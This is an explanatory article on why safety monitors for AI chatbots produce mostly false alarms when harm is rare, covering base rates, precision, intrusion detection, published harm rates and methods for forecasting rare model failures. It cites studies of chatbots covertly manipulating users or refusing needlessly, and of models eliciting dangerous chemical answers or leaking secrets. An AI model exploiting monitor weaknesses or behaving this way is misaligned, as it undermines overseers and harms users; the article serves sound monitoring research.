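# False alarms in predicting rare harmful events: safety monitors, base rates and alert burden

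## Why do rare events produce mostly false alarms?

A safety monitor is an automated system that scores conversations with an AI model, or whole user accounts, for signs of harm and raises an alert when the score is high enough. The harm may be a threat of violence, an attempt to build a weapon or a user close to suicide. Nearly all conversations are free of such harm, so even a monitor that seldom errs can misjudge enough harmless ones to make most of its alerts false. Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. People judge a positive result by how good the test is and forget how rare the condition is. Doctors, weather forecasters and computer security researchers faced this problem long before there were chatbots to monitor, and they produced some of the clearest work on it.

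### From score to action

A monitor gives each conversation a numerical score. The operator picks a threshold, and any conversation that scores above it becomes an alert. A person or a second, more expensive model then reviews the alert, and the company decides whether to act. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but also misses some true ones.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this chain for ChatGPT. Automated tools first flag conversations or accounts. These tools include classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then review what was flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If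 OpenAI then sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. Users can appeal against bans. OpenAI can also take milder measures. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings and limits on sharing, and according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to problematic content in ChatGPT by warning the user or blocking the reply.

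An alert only opens a case, but somebody has to deal with every one. A false alert may waste a reviewer's time, expose a private conversation to a stranger, or block the answer to an innocent question. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. In that statement, it does not say what share of flags its reviewers dismiss.

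### Four outcomes, and a phrase with two meanings

A harmful conversation is a true positive if the monitor flags it and a false negative, or miss, if the monitor lets it pass. A harmless conversation is a false positive if the monitor flags it and a true negative if the monitor lets it pass.

Four ratios follow from these counts. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and it is the figure that matters to the people who read the alerts. Developers can measure recall and the false positive rate on a test set without knowing how common harm is in real use, but they also need that base rate to work out precision.

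A set of tornado forecasts often used in teaching illustrates all four quantities. In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the counts for 2,803 of them. A tornado occurred in 51 cases, of which Finley had forecast 28 and missed 23. He forecast a tornado in another 72 cases when none occurred, and correctly forecast none in the remaining 2,680. The base rate was therefore 1.8%, recall 55%, the false positive rate 2.6% and precision 28%. Finley claimed an accuracy of more than 95%, and on these counts 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. But a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

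"False alarm rate" has two common meanings. Finley's rate was 2.6% if it means the share of cases without a tornado in which he forecast one, and 72% if it means the share of his tornado forecasts that were wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which tests monitors for language models, uses the first meaning, also called the false positive rate, and defines it as the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags. *False alarms and close calls*, on American weather warnings, uses the second meaning and reports a rate of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003, so about one warning in four was right. A reader who mistook 0.76 for a false positive rate would conclude that the weather service had issued warnings on three quarters of all occasions without a tornado.

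Specialists make this mistake too. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) corrects an earlier meteorology article that used "rate" instead of "ratio", the accepted term for the share of event forecasts that are false alarms. It also surveys 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals and finds that 10 used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The confusion is worse in computer security. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found papers that used "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alerts that are false, the share of attacks missed, or the sum or average of two different error rates. One paper compared the false alarm rates of three earlier studies that had not all computed the same quantity. Erbacher would drop the phrase. "False positive rate" is safer for errors among harmless cases, and the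 share of alerts that are false is 100% minus precision.

### The arithmetic

A test of a monitor yields the probability of an alert given that a conversation is harmful. A reviewer with an alert on the screen needs the opposite, the probability that the conversation is harmful given the alert. Bayes' theorem converts the one into the other:

P(harm given alert) = P(alert given harm) × P(harm) / P(alert)

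The first term on the right is recall and the second is the base rate. The third needs a little work. An alert can arise in two ways: the conversation is harmful and the monitor catches it, which has probability recall × base rate, or the conversation is harmless and the monitor flags it anyway, which has probability false positive rate × (1 − base rate). The sum of the two is the probability of an alert, and so

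precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. Odds are the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not: a chance of 1 in 10,000 is odds of 1 to 9,999. The probability that an alert is false has the same denominator as precision, with false positive rate × (1 − base rate) on top. Dividing precision by it makes the denominators cancel, which leaves

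odds that an alert is true = (recall / false positive rate) × odds of harm beforehand

When a monitor raises an alarm, the odds of a real event are the odds beforehand multiplied by the monitor's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false positive rate. The monitor affects the result only through this ratio. For Finley's forecasts, the ratio was 55% over 2.6%, or about 21, and the odds of a tornado beforehand were 51 to 2,752, or about 1 to 54. Multiplying them gives about 0.39, which matches his 28 hits to 72 false alarms.

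Suppose a chatbot service has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. (These are round assumptions, not any company's figures.) Its monitor has a recall of 80%, so it catches 80 of the harmful conversations each day. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the 10,079 alerts, 80 are true, which is a precision of 0.8%. Reviewers read about 125 harmless conversations for every harmful one they find.

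The monitor in this example has a likelihood ratio of 80, so an alert multiplies the odds of harm by that much, and a reviewer who worked through the alerts would find harm far faster than one who picked conversations at random. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so an alert raises them to only about 1 to 125. This problem doesn't show up in the monitor's accuracy, which is 99.0%, and a monitor that never flagged anything would reach 99.99%. Erbacher rejects accuracy as a measure in security because true negatives make up almost all of the score but are of no use to the defender.

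The base rate can be a share of days instead of a share of conversations. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski considers language models that search each day's news for an unusual event. He assumes that the event happens on 1 day in 1,000, and that the models report it on 1% of the days when it doesn't happen and miss it on 1% of the days when it does. Ten out of eleven of their reports are then false alarms. Kucharski chose the example because it is easy to assume that a tool with a 1% error rate would be right 99% of the time.

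For half the alerts to be true, a monitor with 80% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.008%, or one harmless conversation in 12,500. The odds that a conversation is harmful are 1 to 9,999 before an alert, so making them even requires a likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate) of 9,999. A false positive rate of 1%, which would look respectable in most evaluations, is 125 times too high. At 0.008%, the monitor would raise 80 false alerts a day alongside its 80 true ones.

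The table gives precision for other combinations, with recall fixed at 80%.

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 45% | 89% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |

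The values down each diagonal of the table are nearly the same. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall tenfold to keep the same precision. As a rough rule, most alerts are false once the false positive rate exceeds recall multiplied by the base rate.

### Why recall helps so little

Lowering the false positive rate can raise precision much more than raising recall can. Doubling recall improves the odds as much as halving the false positive rate, but recall cannot exceed 100%, and the false positive rate usually has much more room to improve. If the monitor in the example caught every harmful conversation and still had a false positive rate of 1%, precision would rise from 0.8% to 1.0%. If recall stayed at 80%, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 7.4%, and cutting it to 0.01% would raise it to 44%. Going from 80% to 100% recall would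 matter a great deal to the 20 people a day whose conversations the monitor would otherwise miss, but a reviewer would hardly notice the difference in the queue.

Experiments with language models as monitors support this. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had ten models judge whether a chatbot's replies contained any of ten kinds of covert manipulation, including hidden advertising, emotional pressure and needless refusal presented as caution. Half of the test replies were manipulative. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 detected needless refusal with 99% recall and 82% precision. The researchers then used Bayes' theorem to calculate precision at lower base rates and found that it fell sharply at 5%. Their published figures imply a false positive rate of about 22%, which gives a precision of roughly 19% at that base rate. Even 5% is much higher than the base rate in the chatbot example.

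The models differed most when Srivastav and colleagues did not tell them which kind of manipulation to look for. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of the manipulative replies but flagged 66% of the clean ones, while OpenAI's o3 missed 52% and flagged 3%. Claude Opus 4 is the better choice for someone who cares only about misses, but an alert from it multiplies the odds that a reply is manipulative by only about 1.5 (its likelihood ratio), compared with 16 for o3.

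The same figures cast some doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Srivastav and colleagues write that more capable models do not help, citing GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-4.1 but scored slightly lower on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall (0.75 compared with 0.77). But they computed F1 on a test set in which half the replies were manipulative. GPT-5.4 had lower recall, but its false positive rate was 10%, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 7, compared with 4. GPT-5.4 would therefore be the better monitor for rare events. Both ratios are far below 10,000, so the paper's larger point still holds. The rates are averages over ten kinds of manipulation, and the models answered only yes or no, so there was no threshold to raise.

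*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that must flag bad cases in advance, sets its pass mark by assuming that 8% of cases are bad. That figure is the rate of malicious user queries, used as the nearest available proxy. To pass, a monitor must catch at least 75% of the bad cases with a precision of at least 70%. None of the models in the benchmark achieved the balance that its authors think deployment requires. To reach 70% precision with 75% recall, a monitor needs a false positive rate of about 2.8% at a base rate of 8%, but about 0.003% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

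### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The fullest early treatment of the problem for automated monitors came from computer security. An intrusion detection system reads a network's logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson asked how few false alarms such a system would have to produce to be of any use in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The field had largely neglected this question for twenty years.

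He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who also has other duties. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log entries, or audit records, a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, an average from an earlier study of intrusions in system logs. That makes the base rate 20 records in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Grouping the records into events of ten gives the same base rate, with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day.

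The rest of the calculation is the same as the one above, although Axelsson calls recall the "detection rate" and precision the "Bayesian detection rate". If the system catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only 1 harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which he thought more realistic, the figure is 58%. So a large drop in recall lowers precision fairly little, and precision depends mainly on the false positive rate. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks, and that under his assumptions the false positive rate has to be below 1 in 100,000 events.

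One of Axelsson's examples shows the difference between the number of false alarms and their share of all alarms. If the site accepts 100 false alarms a day, which sounds lenient, the false positive rate can be 1 in 1,000. But with at most two real intrusions a day, only about 2% of the alarms are true. Axelsson believed that a security officer would learn to ignore such alarms even with time to check every one. He acknowledged that he had little evidence for this. No one had tested it experimentally in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

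When the system raises no alarm, by contrast, it is nearly always right, whatever its recall, mainly because harmful events are so rare. In the chatbot example, the monitor passes 989,921 conversations, of which 20 are harmful, or about 1 in 50,000. Among all conversations, flagged or not, only 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests. Several systems had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be true. The worst results came mainly from anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. Systems that look for the signatures of known attacks did better, and the best entrant in a large evaluation for the American defence research agency DARPA came close to the requirement.

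Axelsson put little trust in that last result. The evaluation used simulated network traffic, and its organisers had varied the attacks between the training and test data. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the harmless traffic had stayed the same, so the evaluation had not tested how the systems would react to unfamiliar harmless behaviour. He could not check because American export restrictions kept the data from him. The same concern applies to any monitor, because a false positive rate describes the harmless cases it was measured on, and new harmless behaviour can raise it.

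Axelsson's requirement of 1 in 100,000 depends on his guesses, though the form of his argument does not. With twenty intrusions a day instead of two, the requirement would be ten times looser. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and wanted measurements to replace them. He also granted that proving detection systems could never meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could. He expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more logs while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly, so the base rate would keep falling.

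### Twenty years later

Erbacher, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, returned to Axelsson's problem because he thought the field had forgotten it. He reported that systems that do not rely on known signatures still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. Rates had improved at most tenfold in nearly two decades, while the volume of data had grown by much more.

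His main addition is to convert the false alarm rate into a number of staff. His example is a university network that took in 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and at an average of about 871 bytes each, this is some 120 million packets an hour. A system that wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which is close to the best figure he could find for such systems, produces about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine twelve alerts an hour, so the network would need 36,892 analysts on duty, and about 147,600 to fill four shifts, for a single detection tool. For comparison, he cites a survey of security executives at large companies in which 37% reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour.

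Erbacher asks readers to focus on the order of magnitude rather than the exact headcount, which is fair, but the order of magnitude also depends on two choices. He counts single packets, and he admits that grouping the data into whole sessions would reduce the problem. He also assumes that an analyst examines each false alarm separately, although one harmless file transfer might set off thousands of identical alarms. Erbacher says nobody has validated the usual reply to such calculations, that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. This leads to his most useful proposal, that researchers study false positives as closely as the attacks they detect. They report how many attacks of each type they caught, but give only a total for false positives. He wants them to learn what triggers false positives, how alike they are and how easily a later step could remove them.

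The choice of unit matters just as much for chatbots. With a false positive rate of 1% per conversation, someone who has 50 harmless conversations in a month would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alert if the errors fell at random. The errors are probably concentrated among certain users, such as a crime novelist who may set off the monitor every week, while people who ask only for recipes never do.

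## How rare are harmful conversations, and how is the rate estimated?

Precision depends on the base rate of harm, which a developer can learn only from real use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published estimates. These all concern harm to the users themselves, not planned violence or attempts to build a weapon.

### Published rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The share is 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% for signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. OpenAI calls the analysis initial and warns that the numbers may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. Ten months later, NPR's *She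 told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% estimate, which comes to 1.35 million people a week at 900 million weekly users.

Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for disempowerment. A conversation is disempowering if it leaves users with less accurate beliefs, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that go against their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations where disempowerment hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated disempowerment in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

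A transcript rarely shows what users truly value or what they do next, so most of the ratings measure the potential for harm. The study rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted view. Anthropic's summary of the study also gives rates for the other two types of disempowerment.

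| Sign of harm | Share | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit) | 0.15% | users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent (explicit or implicit) | 0.05% | messages | OpenAI |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | messages | OpenAI |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | users active in a week | OpenAI |
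| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | messages | OpenAI |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Severe potential to distort value judgments | about 0.05% | conversations | Anthropic |
| Severe potential to distort actions | about 0.02% | conversations | Anthropic |

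These rates depend heavily on where the line for harm is drawn. Mild potential for disempowerment appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, depending on the type, about twenty times as often as severe distortion of beliefs. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but this measure counts it as agreement when Opus rates a moderate case as severe. Moderate potential to distort beliefs appeared in about 1 in 245 conversations. If Opus rated one in ten such cases as severe, these errors would amount to 0.04% of all conversations, more than half of the reported rate of severe distortion.

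The study's 95% confidence interval for users who seemed to have taken on a distorted view is 0.045% to 0.052%. It is narrow because the sample is huge, and it accounts for sampling error but not for misjudgements by the model. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Haiku's screen also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Both are good reasons to expect an underestimate, but only if Opus rarely flags distortion where there is none.

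OpenAI's newest figures measure how well its models respond once self-harm has come up. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The October 2025 figures still seem to be the latest on how often the subject comes up.

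### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

OpenAI's rates are several times higher per user than per message. The two suicide rates are hard to compare because the per-message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI describes psychosis and mania the same way for both rates, and the per-user rate is seven times the per-message rate.

The gap arises because one message is enough to make a user count, while the user's harmless messages lower the rate per message. Suppose 10,000 users each send 35 messages in a week (an invented figure). At OpenAI's rates, 35 of the 350,000 messages and 7 of the 10,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania, an average of five messages per affected user. If the 35 messages were spread randomly among users, they would come from about 35 different people, and the rate per user would be 0.35% instead of 0.07%.

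The rate also depends on the length of the period. At OpenAI's rate, 15 out of 10,000 people who use ChatGPT every week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any one week. The yearly rate is also 0.15% if they are the same 15 people all year, but 7.8% if they are different people each week. The true figure is presumably in between, but OpenAI's post does not include the number of users who recur from week to week.

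Alert calculations should use the base rate for the unit the monitor scores. On OpenAI's figures, the base rate for psychosis or mania is 1 in 10,000 for a monitor that scores single messages and about 1 in 1,400 for one that scores a user's whole week of messages. The higher base rate makes the weekly monitor's alerts more likely to be correct, other things being equal, but that monitor also processes more harmless text per case, which gives it more chances to raise a false alert.

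The base rate also varies with the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% on software development. A monitor with tolerable precision in a companionship app could therefore be too imprecise to use in a coding tool.

### Correcting the count for the labeller's errors

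Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies count harmful ones with a labeller, a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The labeller may be the monitor itself. The share it flags is the denominator of the precision formula, with the true rate as the base rate:

flagged share = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Take a labeller with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose that 0.1% of conversations are harmful. It correctly flags 0.09% of all conversations and wrongly flags another 1.0%. The total is 1.09%, nearly eleven times the truth. Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

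true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Here that is (1.09% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%.

The flag rate overstates how common a harm is whenever false positives outnumber misses. For this labeller, this happens when fewer than about 9% of conversations are harmful. If 20% were harmful, it would flag only 18.8%.

The correction works only if the company knows the false positive rate very precisely. If it knows only that the rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, the corrected estimate could be anywhere from 0.21%, about twice the true rate, to slightly below zero, which is impossible. Labelling more conversations doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the labeller, not the sample size. To get within a tenth of the true rate, the company would have to know the false positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, which is difficult to measure.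 Errors in recall matter far less. If the company assumed a recall of 80% instead of 90%, its estimate would be 0.11%.

This makes the published figures hard to judge from outside. A labeller that wrongly flagged 0.07% of unaffected users would produce OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. But in the post it gives no error rates for its labellers and does not say whether it corrected the published rates for false positives.

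### Sampling instead of correcting

A company can avoid the correction by having people read a random sample of conversations and count the harmful ones. The sample has to be random. Anthropic, for example, keeps Claude conversations only for a limited time, so it looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. But people tend to rate conversations that stand out, and Anthropic could not tell whether the increase came from a change in how people used Claude or in who gave ratings.

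Random sampling is inefficient when harm is rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, people who read 10,000 conversations will find about ten harmful ones, and by chance the count could easily be 6 or 14. Readers also make mistakes, and wrongly marking 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful would double the estimate. Such errors are plausible. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether a model's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Random sampling also requires people to read private conversations, mostly without any reason to suspect harm. Sharma and colleagues had models read the conversations instead, partly to protect users' privacy.

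Sampling by score makes better use of the readers' time, because they see more of the conversations that the labeller scores as suspicious. In a set of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, the same labeller as before flags 10,890, of which 900 are harmful, and misses the other 100 harmful ones. Readers then check 2,000 of the flagged conversations and 8,000 of the rest, chosen at random within each group. Each flagged conversation they read represents about 5.4 flagged conversations, and each unflagged one represents about 124 unflagged ones. On average they find 165 harmful conversations in the flagged group, which scales up to 900, and 0.8 in the other group, which scales up to 100. The typical error in the estimated total is about 130 conversations, compared with about 320 if they had drawn all 10,000 at random from the full set. Drawing from the full set would require about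 six times as much reading to be as accurate.

With this method the company doesn't need to know the labeller's recall or false positive rate. A poor labeller makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The company must still check some low-scoring conversations, because readers who looked only at flagged ones would arrive at 900 and miss the 100 that the labeller didn't flag.

### Forecasting a model's failures before release

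Before releasing a model, developers also want to know how often it will itself do harm, for instance by explaining how to make a chemical weapon. A test with a few thousand queries may reveal no failures in a model that will answer billions of queries a day. Researchers have nevertheless found ways to estimate the rate. Developers can use such a forecast to estimate how many failures to expect, but they still need a monitor to find the individual conversations where failures occur.

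Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a query 999 times and answer it the thousandth time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. A single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, but researchers can use elicitation probabilities to rank queries by risk even if none has produced a failure yet.

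Their method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in the test. Among 1,000 test queries, the riskiest represents the top 1 in 1,000 and the tenth riskiest the top 1 in 100. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and compare the scores with the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line at the high end:

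log(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. About 1/n of all queries score at least as high as the riskiest query in a sample of n, so the forecast score for that query is −(log n + b) / a. The method then converts this score back into a probability.

As an invented example of how such a forecast grows, suppose the tenth riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, the riskiest has 10^−3, and the eight between them lie on the line. The exponent of −3 is three quarters of −4, and each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by three quarters again. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is therefore 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 it is 10^−1.6875, or 2.1%.

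In the main test, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability that a query would elicit one fixed harmful sentence, instead of judging whole replies. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

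The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were so small that an error of this size makes no practical difference.

Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of queries would have an elicitation probability above a chosen level, which is closer to a base rate. They chose levels that few or none of the test queries had reached, and their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with thousands for the simpler method. They also found that even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply can be high because there are so many queries. A developer who blocks only the few worst queries may therefore leave much of the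 risk in place.

The tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the test queries came from the same source as those in the simulated deployment. Real users may ask for things that no tester thought of, and attackers adapt to the model. In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed the method's error mathematically and found that it usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer mistake and is consistent with 34% of forecasts being too low. But it can predict too little if the test misses a rare type of query on which the model fails badly. In one of their experiments, a program had to cross a grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. A test of 100 grids has an 86% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none,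 the line is fitted only to the harmless grids.

Schwarzer and Niekum saw the same effect in a small language model that had to keep a password secret. In one illustrative case, the forecast put the highest probability of a leak at about 35%, but the actual figure was about 93%. To fix this, they train the model until its failures follow the straight line. At first this often made models more predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk on a query. The forecasts then improved greatly, and the worst leaks became much less likely. The experiments are small and the rare failures are artificial, so it is unclear whether the method works on the failures of a large commercial model.

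Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, deal with an earlier step, measuring the elicitation probability of a query from whole replies instead of one fixed sentence. Plain repetition is expensive. If a query produces a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000, a researcher who samples 500 replies has only about a 5% chance of seeing even one. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this unsafe version, and multiply each harmful reply by a weight:

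weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times more likely to come from that version than from the original. Each harmful reply then counts as one thousandth of a reply, so the 50 add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. In the paper's tests, this method matched plain repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

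The tests also showed that checking a single reply per query can miss most of the queries a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a query, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A forecast based on one wording of each query could therefore be far off.

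Angell and colleagues report that their estimates for 30% of the reworded queries predicted the worst risks among the other 70%. This is a fairly easy test, since they split the rewordings at random and most of the remaining queries closely resembled some in the first group. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models. And it relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful, which can introduce false positives. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like about 11 in 10,000, however efficient the sampling.

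## How can a very low false positive rate be measured?

In the chatbot example, half of the monitor's alerts are true only if its false positive rate is about 0.008%. Most published tests contain too few harmless cases to measure a rate that low.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

Suppose a monitor flags none of the n harmless cases in a test. Its false positive rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can fail to turn up by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positive in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

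e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Zero false positives in 1,000 harmless cases rule out only rates above 0.3%. Ruling out rates above 0.008% takes 37,500 such cases with no false positives.

Even a good monitor will often fail this test. One with a true rate of 0.004%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives in 37,500 cases. A developer can allow for some false positives, but then needs a larger test.

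| False positives found | Harmless cases needed to show a rate below 0.008% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37,500 |
| 1 | 59,300 |
| 2 | 78,700 |
| 5 | 131,400 |
| 10 | 212,000 |

With 212,000 cases and up to ten errors allowed, the same monitor would pass about three times in four.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. If 750 users supply 50 conversations each, the developer learns less than from 37,500 conversations with different people, because a monitor that wrongly flags one conversation because of the user's style may wrongly flag all 50. The cases must also be correctly labelled as harmless. If 0.1% of the 37,500 are actually harmful, a monitor with 80% recall will correctly flag about 30 of them. It will then appear to have a false positive rate of 0.08%, ten times the requirement, even if it flags no harmless conversations.

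Real audits are much smaller. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, on 2,332 invented cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of Ukrainian with other languages. The cases covered six kinds of harm, and about half were harmful. In English, the service caught 85% to 94% of the harmful cases, depending on the kind of harm. It flagged no harmless cases for payment fraud, romance scams or gambling harm.

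Each of those three categories had only 115 to 118 harmless English cases, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. The 3/n rule gives a lower figure, about 2.6%, because Tuzhykov used a two-sided interval, which is wider. At a 3.2% false positive rate, about one flag in five would be correct on a platform where 1% of messages are harmful. In the other three categories, the service wrongly flagged nine cases, for rates of 1.7% to 4.3%. At the same 1% base rate, 18% to 36% of flags would be correct. If 1 message in 10,000 were harmful, there would be roughly 190 to 460 false flags for every true one.

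The vendor engaged a software company, ImproveIT Solutions, to commission and fund the audit. The vendor supplied free access and the testing software, but Tuzhykov says it had no editorial control. He has released the test cases but not the decision on each, because the vendor treats the service's responses as confidential. Other researchers would have to rerun the test to check his counts.

### Which harmless cases

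A false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. Tuzhykov made most of his difficult. For the hardest type, he removed everything harmful from a harmful message, such as a request for money, but kept most of the words. The service flagged 5.8% of these, 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics, such as a bank's real warning, and none of the 358 educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages. A tester could have reported any rate from zero to 5.8% for the same service by changing the mix of cases.

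Difficult harmless cases are hard to write. An OpenAI language model checked the first batch without access to the labels and classified 38 of the 71 edited messages written by Google's Gemini as still harmful. Tuzhykov tightened the instructions and had those cases rewritten, but some edited messages may still have been harmful. The service flagged 7 of 36 edited messages written in Ukrainian, compared with 3 of 111 in English, and he could not tell whether the service is less accurate in Ukrainian or whether the Ukrainian messages kept more of the harmful content.

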